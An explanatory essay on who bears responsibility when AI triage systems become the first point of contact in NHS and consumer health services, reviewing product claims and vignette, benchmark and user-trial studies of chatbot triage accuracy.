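# Who carries the safety burden when AI becomes the first point of contact

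## The gatekeeper's job and who takes it over

A first-contact system is an AI system that a person reaches before any human and that decides what happens next or advises on it. Receptionists, nurses, volunteers and agents used to hear requests first and decide who got help, how fast and from whom. Health services, crisis lines and help desks are now giving this work to first-contact systems. Most requests are ordinary, and a mistake means a wasted appointment or a second phone call, but in a few cases a mistake can lead to a death.

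It is not settled who answers for that mistake. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the healthcare organisation is generally liable for clinical decisions. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, point out that autonomous systems could complicate this, and that it is still unclear how healthcare providers, technology developers and regulators would divide the responsibility. Their paper is the protocol for an evaluation of AI at the NHS's point of first contact. England is a good place to begin because the NHS there is already installing these systems at scale, though the evaluation is not due to finish until January 2027.

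### What a gatekeeper does

In an English GP (family doctor) practice, the gatekeeper is usually a receptionist. On NHS 111, the national service for urgent problems that are not obviously emergencies, it is often a call handler following a scripted assessment. On a crisis line it is a volunteer, and at a bank or housing office it is a help-desk agent. Their training and the stakes differ a great deal, but their tasks are much the same.

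The gatekeeper takes the request in the caller's own words and asks follow-up questions to fill gaps and test whether the stated problem is the real one. Someone who rings a crisis line about insomnia may have another reason for calling, and a customer in a hurry to move money may have a fraudster on another line. Good gatekeepers notice what callers leave out, from a pause, a slurred word or a voice in the background. They then triage the request, sorting it by urgency, and assign a disposition, the outcome of triage, such as self-care, a routine appointment or an ambulance. They escalate cases beyond their competence, which in a first-contact system means passing the case from the AI to a human or an emergency service.

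Triage means deciding how long a problem can safely wait and who should look at it, which a receptionist can do without knowing what is wrong. The decision is usually spread over time and across staff, software and office routine. Shaw and colleagues cite research that calls this "triage choreography". NHS 111 already uses fixed algorithms that follow a largely linear path through the symptoms and may send people to a higher level of care as a precaution when information is short. AI is therefore seldom replacing a person who worked unaided.

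### One caller, two lines

Suppose a 58-year-old man wakes with tightness across his chest. He is having a heart attack but blames a cold. The numbers mark the points where an error can occur.

A man with chest tightness rings his practice at eight, when many other patients are calling, and may give up in the queue (1). If he gets through, he says he is "a bit chesty", and the receptionist may write down a cough (2). She can ask whether the tightness spreads to his arm or jaw and whether he is sweating, but on a bad morning she may ask neither (3). She may hear him stop for air in mid-sentence, or miss it (4). She then chooses a disposition, which should be an ambulance (5). A same-day appointment would be under-triage, a less urgent disposition than the case needs. If he had only strained a muscle, an ambulance would be over-triage, a more urgent disposition than needed, and the next caller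 might wait longer for one. The last step is the handover (6). She tells him to hang up and dial 999, but he decides to wait and see how he feels after lunch.

Suppose he opens an app instead. There is no queue, which removes a real hazard, but a login or a form that times out can stop him just as surely (1). He types "bit chesty since this morning". Language software can help interpret this. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that treats "feeling pressure in chest" as equivalent to angina. But the same software could file "chesty" under coughs (2), and every follow-up question would then be sensible for a cough but about the wrong illness. Even if the app asks the right question, about chest pain, he may tick "no" because to him tightness is not pain (3). Software does not skip questions on a busy morning, but a text form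 can't pick up the sound of his breathing or the look of his face, and his wife, who would have said he looks grey, is in the next room (4).

The disposition (5) comes from a fixed scale. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Smart Triage* lists the five levels used by the British company Rapid Health's product of the same name: black for an emergency, red for the same day, amber for the next day, yellow for within five days and green for routine. A red rating gives our man an appointment this afternoon. The handover (6) then depends on rules that the practice has chosen. In its service definition for NHS buyers, *GP Triage* (2026), GP Triage Ltd says its product follows the practice's fallback rules when no suitable slot is free. These rules may put the patient on the duty clinician's list or ask him to phone the practice. If he has to phone, he joins the eight o'clock queue after all, having lost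 some time.

Both lines can fail at all six points, but a receptionist's lapse harms one caller, while a fault in how software interprets "chesty" recurs for everyone who types the word, at every practice with the same version, until somebody notices. The maker can then repair the fault everywhere at once, which no one can do with receptionists. Which line errs more often is a separate question, and Shaw and colleagues write that the comparison with human triage needs more research.

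That research often measures sensitivity, the share of true emergencies that the system flags, and specificity, the share of non-emergencies that it leaves unflagged. If a system receives 1,000 requests, ten of them emergencies, and flags eight of the ten and 50 of the other 990, its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is about 95%, and it is right 94.8% of the time. A system that flagged nobody would be right 99% of the time but miss every emergency, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. Tail safety is safety in the rare cases where an error does severe harm. Researchers often test it with vignettes, which are written patient cases with an agreed correct triage decision, because real emergencies are too few and too scattered to collect quickly.

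### AI that advises staff

Alamoudi and colleagues define AI triage as a digital system that collects what patients report and recommends urgency or routing, "with or without clinician oversight". Whether there is oversight matters most in determining who carries the safety burden. When staff review each case before anything happens, a human is still the gatekeeper and the AI prepares the case for review.

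In one such project, at the University of Oxford, the AI summarizes the patient's request and adds a complexity score from the medical record, and a clinician uses both to triage the patient in less than three minutes. The clinician's review is a real safeguard, but it is only as good as the summary. If the summary mentions a cough but leaves out the chest tightness, the clinician will assess the patient for a cough alone.

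AI triage appeals to practices because of the volume of online requests they have to sort. Alamoudi and colleagues report that patients in England sent GP practices about 2.7 million online consultation requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. Many of the systems that collect these requests contain no AI. In NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025), a survey of suppliers in the South East, suppliers confirmed AI triage and routing in 136 of the region's roughly 650 practices. One product, Anima, accounted for 93 of them. The true number is probably higher, since Rapid Health and PATCHS, two known suppliers of AI triage, either reported zero or did not answer. The count also does not separate practices where staff check every request from those where they do not.

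### AI that routes people without human review

Smart Triage is the clearest case in England of software that does the gatekeeper's whole job. The patient answers questions, the software assigns an urgency level, and the patient books one of the slots on offer. It covers more than 200 practices and practice networks and around three million patients, about one in twenty people in England, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. Since April 2026, over a million of those patients have been able to use it inside the NHS App, the health service's phone app, according to Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026).

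Sources that quote the 91% figure for Smart Triage differ on what it measures. *Rapid Health Smart Triage Review (2026)* (2026), on the blog iatroX, gives it as the share of *requests* for which the product removes manual triage. The figure comes from an evaluation that the consultancy Unity Insights carried out at one practice, the Groves Medical Centre on the edge of London, between October 2023 and February 2024, with funding from a regional NHS innovation body. Two reports from the time, Health Tech World's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in waiting times* (2024) and Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, say instead that the system allocated 91% of *appointments* without staff or clinical intervention.

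The two statements have different denominators. A request that ends in self-care advice, a referral to a pharmacy or an instruction to dial 999 may produce no appointment, and those are the outcomes where a wrong triage decision turns someone away. We therefore can't tell from the 91% how many requests went unreviewed. Health Tech World's *Practice provides a step-change improvement to patient access with Rapid Health* gives a comparable figure, with the same limit, for a second practice, in Sutton Coldfield, where patients booked 82% of Smart Triage appointments straight after the online assessment. Neither figure measures safety. The Groves findings listed in the two reports cover waiting times, phone calls, repeat visits and staffing, but not the rate of under-triage.

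Other claims are also weaker than they first appear. Rapid Health's publicity cites 33% more positive patient feedback, which matches a figure from another customer, GP at Hand. *Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Triage in Primary Care* (Suwar, 2024) reports that satisfaction at the Groves fell from 93% to 89% after the change. The company advertises AI, but Suwar, a trainee GP and clinical AI fellow, describes the product as rule-based, with "no machine learning". The label makes no difference to the man with the tight chest, but it matters for responsibility, because a purely rule-based product has no model developer behind it, and somebody chose each rule and can be asked to defend it.

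Shaw and colleagues write that in AI-enabled triage final decisions "remain subject to human review" and that fully automated systems are not widespread in the NHS. Three million patients in a whole country may be consistent with "not widespread". Appointments allocated without staff are harder to reconcile with the claim about human review, unless a case counts as reviewed whenever someone could review it. The suppliers do rely on clinicians being able to step in. In *GP Triage*, clinicians can see every request on a dashboard and can reassign or escalate it, but "do not have to perform the initial triage". They may not look at every case, since a busy practice buys the product so that nobody needs to.

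### The NHS App plan

NHS England announced in July 2026 that it would speed up the rollout of its own triage tool in the NHS App. The tool, called My NHS GP in Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, is separate from the Smart Triage integration. It adapts its questions to the patient's answers and points them towards a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, it should reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and every user of the app by April 2028. Patients will still be able to contact their practice as they do now.

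Official descriptions don't make clear how much a human will check. According to NHS England's announcement, the tool will either direct patients to a service or give clinicians the information to prioritise them. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a narrower process in the pilot, in which a clinician reviews the AI's summary before anyone contacts the patient. An earlier NHS England page, *The NHS App from digital front door to lifelong companion*, says that AI-assisted triage "will include clinical review". If the announcement literally means "either", software alone will decide where some patients go. A national service would then have moved from advising staff to directing patients while keeping the same name.

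The public evidence is a single figure from Wealden Ridge, a Sussex practice serving 23,000 patients, where the tool cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, noted that this figure had not been independently published. Pulse added that NHS England had not disclosed how many patients used the tool, or whether demand had simply moved from the phone to the app. Any working online form should shorten phone queues, whether or not it is safe.

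Scale makes the gap serious. NHS England says the app already sends about 3.5 million visits a month to online consultation services. If one in 10,000 of those ended in a dangerous misdirection, that would be 350 a month, yet a practice the size of Wealden Ridge might not see any during a pilot. Starting with 200,000 people resembles staged authorisation, in which a system is first deployed under supervision and then more widely as real-world evidence accumulates, but here the date for the final stage was set before the first stage had produced evidence.

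### General chatbots

Many people now consult a chatbot before they contact any service. When OpenAI launched its consumer product ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it reported that more than 230 million people worldwide were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. This is the company's own figure. It includes questions about diet and exercise as well as symptoms, and it does not show how many people were deciding whether to seek care. Still, one per cent of it would exceed the number of online requests that all of England's GP practices receive in a week.

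Practices don't configure these chatbots, and duty doctors have no dashboard for monitoring the conversations. If the man with the tight chest asks one whether he should worry and is reassured, no health service has a record that he asked. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, 2026) therefore had to test the product from outside, using 60 vignettes written by clinicians.

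### The chain of actors

Between the training of a model and the advice on a patient's screen there can be several organisations. The model developer trains the general AI model. The product maker builds the first-contact system, often on another company's model. The deployer is the hospital, practice, charity, agency or firm that puts it in front of the public. What each can see and change varies by contract, but the usual pattern is this:

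| Actor | Can usually see | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results; some traffic, where contracts allow | The model's general behaviour, for every product built on it |
| Product maker | Questions, answers and dispositions across all its customers | Clinical logic, wording, thresholds, triggers for escalation |
| Deployer | Local requests, complaints and some patient outcomes | Routing rules, appointment capacity, staffing, whether to use the product |
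| Clinician | The cases that reach the dashboard or the consulting room | The disposition of a single case |
| Regulator | The maker's evidence and reported incidents | Conditions for selling the product, or its withdrawal |
| User | Their own symptoms and the screen | What they type, and whether they follow the advice |

*GP Triage* is a real example that involves an additional company. GP Triage Ltd takes its AI assessment module from a partner company and builds the booking, messaging and dashboard layer around it. The practice sets slot types and fallback rules. The firm says the module is software as a medical device, meaning software that has a medical purpose of its own and that regulators treat as a device, but that the surrounding layer is not a device. This distinction depends largely on the intended purpose, which is what the maker says the product is for. A patient who receives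 a correct urgency rating but finds no free slot can therefore come to harm in the part of the product that device law, on this reading, does not cover.

Even a careful buyer cannot always tell who controls which parts of the system. Under Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026), the company controls the clinical logic and practices can change only what happens to the outputs. Suwar's slides, from a little over a year earlier, describe pathways and decision-making that practices can customise, though the product may have changed in between. A practice can hardly be held responsible for the wording of clinical questions it cannot change, but it can be for sending "urgent" patients to a full duty list.

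Whoever sees the harm often can't prevent the next case. A GP who sees our man a week later, after he has survived a heart attack, can treat him and complain, but only the product maker can change how the software interprets "chesty", and it may never learn what happened to him. Post-market surveillance, which means collecting safety data once a product is in use and acting on it, should get that information to the product maker. HTN reported that 65% of respondents to a call for views from a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare pointed to a need for more of it. Fewer parties are involved with a general chatbot. OpenAI is both model developer and product maker, there is no deployer or clinician, and only the person who asked the question is in a position to catch a wrong answer.

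## Tests with written patient cases

Outside researchers usually look for a chatbot's mistakes with vignettes, which are written patient cases. Because no real patients are involved, a researcher can present the same asthma attack sixteen times with small changes, even in the week a product launches.

Clinicians write the cases and settle on a scale of dispositions. Several doctors then decide independently which disposition each case needs, ideally from published guidelines, and compare their answers. The researchers make copies of each case that differ in details such as the patient's race or a friend's reassuring remark, so that they can trace a change in the system's answer to a particular detail. They submit each copy in a fresh conversation and score the system's answer against the doctors' for under-triage and over-triage.

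Researchers who test a system with written patient cases have to decide whether the case includes test results, whether the system may ask questions, and whether it must answer with a single letter or in prose. Much of the dispute over the ChatGPT Health study is about these choices.

### ChatGPT Health in its first week

Ramaswamy and his team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, collected their main results between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of the product's launch. At the time, it ran on a model called gpt-5-mini.

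The study used 60 vignettes, made from 30 scenarios across 21 clinical domains, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians placed each vignette on a four-level scale: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours and D for going to the emergency department now. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.90 out of 1. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and for the other half the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

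The team then varied whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of transport. These four details gave 16 combinations for each vignette and 960 responses in all. The team prompted the system to use only the information in the message, explain itself briefly, choose one letter and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

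On the vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It was right in 93% of responses at level B and 77% at level C, but in 48% of responses to emergencies and 35% of responses to cases where the patient could stay at home. It under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), always to level C. It over-triaged the patient in 83 of 128 non-urgent responses (65%), mostly to a routine appointment and never to the emergency department.

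Adding findings such as test results to the symptoms reduced over-triage from 95% to 34% of the non-urgent responses. From symptoms alone, the system told a young man with a sore throat and a slight fever to see a doctor within two days in 13 of 16 responses. When the case also included a negative strep test and a normal blood count, it told him to stay at home every time. Few people at home have a blood count, so the 95% figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

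### Two illnesses behind the 52%

All 64 emergency responses concern two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for twelve hours and has used his inhaler four times with only partial relief. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. According to Ramaswamy's supplement, the system under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses. It under-triaged the DKA patient in five of the 16 responses that included laboratory results and none of the 16 without them.

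In the explanation that came with its letter for the asthma case, the system noted that raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". In the DKA case, it named the condition correctly but treated normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring. Ramaswamy described the chatbot as "waiting for the emergency to become undeniable", in an interview in Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026).

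On 27 January the team also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The system sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. If the original test had included those four, the under-triage rate would have been 33 of 192, or 17%. Both this rate and the original rate depend on which emergencies the team chose, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies. The results better support the narrower finding that the system failed on emergencies still developing and not on those with unmistakable signs, though two illnesses are limited evidence even for that.

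Another small comparison shows how much the choice of cases matters. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini sent all five emergency cases, including sepsis and a blood clot in the lung, to the emergency department. The NHS 111 online symptom checker missed one of the five, advising a call with a nurse for sudden, sight-threatening glaucoma.

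### The friend's remark and the crisis banner

The most quoted number after the 52% is an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. It applies only to the borderline vignettes, where the system's answer shifted from its usual level in 8 of 240 responses without such a remark and in 32 of 240 with one. Those raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The 11.7 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6.

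Some of the remarks were false alarms rather than false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. On the clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was slightly lower with a remark than without, but the difference could be due to chance. Ramaswamy's team therefore showed that a bystander's opinion can move the system from one defensible answer to another. That still matters when the two answers are "go now" and "see someone within two days", and the system already gave the second in 73% of such cases.

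Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, but the data are too sparse to rule one out. They are consistent with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 percentage points higher than for white patients.

The team also recorded when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner for the US suicide and crisis line. It appeared for only four of 14 psychiatric vignettes. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the case had no laboratory results and in none when the results were normal, although blood tests do not measure suicide risk. The senior author calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. The data in the supplement fit "inconsistent" better than "inverted". The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses where the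 patient had a method in mind and in 23 of 96 where the patient had active thoughts but no method. Each of those counts comes from a single scenario.

### What the reviewers doubted

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* published with the article, one reviewer thought that people in a true emergency would call 911 rather than consult a chatbot. The authors replied that ChatGPT Health is available day and night and doesn't turn emergencies away, and that HealthBench, OpenAI's own health benchmark, includes emergency referrals.

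Another reviewer thought the prompts weren't representative of what a real patient would write and suggested letting the system answer freely. The authors replied that limiting answers to a single letter made scoring reproducible, and acknowledged that they had tried no other wording. In the final round, the same reviewer pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions and that, since the 16 variations mostly left the answers unchanged, the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". This is the most damaging comment in the review file, because 15 wrong answers out of 16 on one asthma text are closer to one repeated failure than to 15 separate failures.

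The exchange also showed that ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. The difference disappeared after adjustment for case difficulty, so a product maker could not have used the confidence score to decide which cases to escalate.

According to Digital Health Insights, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that people are meant to use ChatGPT Health over several turns, adding context as they answer follow-up questions, and not to rely on a single prompt. The authors answer that their vignettes were tidier than anything a patient would type, so performance with incomplete information "is unlikely to be superior". Their answer addresses messy input but not dialogue, because a system that asks a good question may obtain the fact that settles the case. Trials with users are needed to show what happens when real people hold that conversation, but vignettes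 can test whether models ask the question at all.

### The same cases in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues reran the 60 vignettes on six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia.

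An earlier version of their paper, from March, argued that the exam-like format caused the models' failures and that natural conversation prevented them. The evidence came from 17 of their own scenarios, on which five models scored 6.4 points higher with patient-style messages. The most striking result was in the asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Both Claude models got the case right either way. On the original vignettes, the effect reversed and they withdrew the general claim. Overall accuracy there was 81.8% with the original prompt and 78.7% when the models read the same facts in a patient's voice and answered in prose.

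The table shows how many responses sent the patient to the emergency department. The figures for ChatGPT Health come from Ramaswamy's supplement, and those for the newer models come from Fraile Navarro and colleagues. Where the table gives two numbers, the two AI judges that converted prose responses into letters disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Newer models, original prompt | Newer models, patient's voice, prose answer | Newer models, patient's voice, one letter |
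|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with findings | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DKA, with findings | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage, all four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The first two columns are not quite comparable. The ChatGPT Health figures pool all 16 variations, whereas the newer models were tested only on the basic version, in which the patient is a white man, no friend comments, and nothing obstructs access to care. On that version, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies, and its accuracy over all 60 vignettes was 80.0%, slightly below the newer models' 81.8%.

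The 50% in the prose column depends on how the judges scored conditional advice. For the DKA patient without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they recorded a C. Every under-triaged prose answer in that column was a C of this kind. Such advice is plainly better than "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but it leaves a sick patient to decide whether to go to the emergency department. The authors acknowledge that the model generated a new answer for each format, so they cannot separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring.

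So the 52% does not apply to AI models in general, and the newer models did not repeat the failure on DKA with laboratory results. The asthma case with symptoms alone remained difficult in every format, though not for every model. GPT-5.2, tested separately, recommended the emergency department in all 16 variations of it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven, and in only nine of the 16 variations of the DKA case that ChatGPT Health had got right every time.

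Doctors also disagree about whether the asthma answers were wrong. A physician who audited a sample of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think that a patient able to speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses had to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy's three physicians, working from asthma guidelines, thought he did. The judgment of three doctors using guidelines carries more weight than that of one working without them, but all four co-wrote the papers in question, and no independent panel has yet reviewed the case.

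In a side experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues placed a long instruction before each case, asking the model to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs to be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant then reached 90.0%, the highest score in the paper, though this was a single run. The result bears on who controls safety because product makers write instructions of this sort. Two products built on the same model may therefore triage differently, and a test of the model alone does not show that either is safe.

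### Whether the model asks before it advises

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested the step that the ChatGPT Health study had ruled out. The benchmark, published in August, releases each case in one to three stages, as a patient might disclose it. At each stage the model sees everything the patient has said so far, and the right response may be to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. If someone writes only that they feel dizzy and want to know what to do, the model should ask a question. When Hua and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT-5.5 in May, it first advised sitting down, then gave a long list of reasons to call 911 and some common causes, and put its questions last.

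The benchmark has 500 cases and 1,059 stages, reconstructed from existing medical dialogues and consultations. The authors ran 11 models on 269 stages held back from development. Each model answered once with the patient's words alone and once with a brief added instruction to be safe and action-oriented. The main score, macro-F1, accounts for both missed cases and false alarms in each of the four responses, then averages the four equally. A perfect score is 100. The models scored between 31.2 and 50.4 without the instruction and between 46.9 and 63.4 with it.

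The models' most common weakness was failing to seek more information. When that was the right action, they did so 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. They mostly recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. This weakens OpenAI's defence of its product, because a conversation can only correct poor triage if the system starts one. It doesn't refute the defence, because Hua and colleagues tested models and not ChatGPT Health.

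A model can have a high average score and still miss many urgent cases. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 44.5 to 63.4, the highest score of any model, but the share of urgent cases it missed also rose, from 15.7% to 23.5%. GPT-5.5 scored only 50.3 but missed 9.8%, though its caution also led it to recommend professional care in 57% of the stages that did not yet call for it. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 13.7%, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, missed 56.9%. There were only 51 urgent stages, of which Haiku missed 12, GPT-5.5 five, Opus seven and HuatuoGPT 29. A deployer choosing by average score would have picked Haiku, which missed more than twice as many urgent cases as GPT-5.5.

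The benchmark also has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases, classified every answer and was one of the models under test, although two human reviewers agreed with 95% and 85% of its classifications in a sample. A length limit may have cut off about 9% of the answers before they made their main point. The patient's next message is fixed in advance, whatever the model asks. CARE-Bench also counts same-day care as "urgent care", so the answer that counted as under-triage in the prose version of the DKA case would be correct here.

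### A language model against fixed questions

Many services already use software that asks set questions, so it matters whether a language model does better. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) compared the two in November to demonstrate SAFE-Triage. This framework combines clinicians' ratings, automatic measures, an AI judge and simulated cases to score clinical performance, communication with the patient and the tool's summary for staff.

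The first tool used GPT-5.2 for every step. In the second, a statistical model estimated urgency from age, sex, two long-term conditions and the main complaint. A decision tree then determined which yes/no questions the patient got and adjusted the estimate for particular symptoms. A language model only rephrased the questions and wrote up the result, so it played no part in setting the urgency level.

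The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records, and were rated on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for the most urgent patients to 5 for the least. On 10,030 records, the GPT-5.2 tool matched the hospital's level in 57.5% of cases and the statistical version in 42.8%. The GPT-5.2 tool rated patients as less urgent than the hospital did (under-triage) in 13.1% of cases, compared with 29.8% for the statistical version. The two tools rated patients as more urgent (over-triage) about equally often, in 29.5% and 27.4% of cases. Two clinicians who rated the tools on 40 longer vignettes also preferred the GPT-5.2 tool, by 5.75 to 4.63 on a six-point scale, but they knew which tool they were rating.

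Both tools did worse on the sickest patients than their averages suggest. The GPT-5.2 tool assigned 67.1% of level 1 patients a less urgent level, almost always level 2. The statistical version assigned 85.1% of them a less urgent level, and put 45.1% at level 3 or below. A person at home would normally need an emergency department at either level 1 or level 2, so a drop to level 3 is more dangerous than a drop to level 2.

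The ranking did not hold in every test. In 12 simulated cases of stroke, heart attack and blood clots in the lung, the GPT-5.2 tool named the right illness more often but under-triaged three cases, while the statistical version under-triaged one. Twelve cases are too few to overturn the larger result, but they are a reason not to assume that a tool good at diagnosis is also good at triage. The statistical version was also more consistent. It gave each of the 40 vignettes the same urgency level in all 20 repeats, whereas the GPT-5.2 tool gave its most common answer 85% of the time. A consistent tool can still be wrong, but its errors are easier to find and fix because they recur in the same form.

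Heerschap and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the gap to fixed questions as such, because the tools also differed in their urgency model, their questions and, for many steps, their language model. GPT-4o did much of the writing for the statistical version, which also treated any symptom missing from the record as absent. On the other hand, they tested that version on the same records they had used to build it, which should have improved its results. The result is evidence against this particular design, but weaker evidence about a product like Smart Triage, whose makers wrote the rules by hand.

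A larger problem with applying the results to first contact is that every patient in the 10,030 records was admitted to hospital, and only 43 were at levels 4 or 5. The test therefore cannot show whether either tool would safely tell someone to stay at home. Triage nurses set the reference levels, and they could see the patients and had vital signs, which neither tool received. Some of the apparent errors may therefore reflect missing information.

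### What a written case can establish

Vignettes are most useful for finding faults. If a system repeatedly tells a patient with DKA and laboratory results to wait, its maker has a fault to fix, however common or rare such patients are. The maker can also run the case again after every update. Changing one detail at a time can show causes that hospital records would not show, such as the effect of normal blood tests on the crisis banner. Passing a vignette proves much less than failing one, since a system that handles stroke and meningitis perfectly may still fail on a worsening asthma attack.

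Vignettes cannot measure how often a system makes dangerous errors in use, because researchers choose the mix of cases. They also test only part of the gatekeeper's job. The man who types "bit chesty" fails to get help partly because of how he describes his symptoms, but a written case usually begins after a clinician has put the complaint into clear words. The system also cannot hear a patient's breathlessness in a written case, and the case ends before the patient decides whether to go to hospital. Staged disclosure and simulated patients bring back some of the questioning, but SAFE-Triage's simulated patient for the GPT-5.2 tool expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies, less often than real patients usually do.

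The results also become outdated quickly. The ChatGPT Health findings concern gpt-5-mini in January 2026, and none of the later studies retested that product. In June, OpenAI announced in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Physicians who compared 3,500 responses for OpenAI found that the model missed fewer warning signs and referrals than older models, and fewer than doctors writing their own answers. The announcement gives no under-triage rate for emergencies to compare with the 52%. The newest models in the independent tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both in CARE-Bench, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each released newer models since.

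## Trials and clinics with real people

OpenAI defends ChatGPT Health on the grounds that people talk with it over several turns, which assumes that the talking helps. At home, a person has to notice the relevant facts, guess which are worth typing, make sense of the reply and act on it. The man with the tight chest won't mention that he is sweating if he thinks he has a cold. Offered several possible causes, he may settle on the mildest, and he can close the app whenever the questions become tedious. A GP who co-wrote the trial described below writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that patients describe symptoms vaguely and can misunderstand explanations.

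### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024, having registered their design and analysis in advance. They published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and revised them until they agreed which of five levels of care was right for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

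The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, each running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose what level of care to seek and named the conditions behind the choice. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 answers per group.

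When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right disposition about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

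The sixty-point gap is in naming the illness, which a gatekeeper doesn't have to do. The gap on disposition is about twelve points, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance. The models themselves were also poor at triage. Even GPT-4o, the best of them, got only 64.7% of dispositions right. People were therefore working with mediocre triage advice rather than spoiling excellent advice, and they ended up no better off than those with a search engine.

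In all four groups, people tended to underestimate the urgency. The trial does not give an under-triage rate for emergencies, because it also marked people wrong for choosing the emergency department when the doctors wanted an ambulance. The overall figure of 43% correct is the score of all participants, including the control group, although a column in BMJ Future Health (2026) treats it as the chatbots' own. The distinction matters for responsibility because a developer's model could pass a test without helping the people who use it.

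### Where the conversations broke down

During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition between 66% and 73% of the time, compared with over 90% when they were given the whole scenario. Part of the drop came from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 of the opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

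People also failed to use the models' suggestions. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations but in only about a third of final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that people then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking from the suggestions at random.

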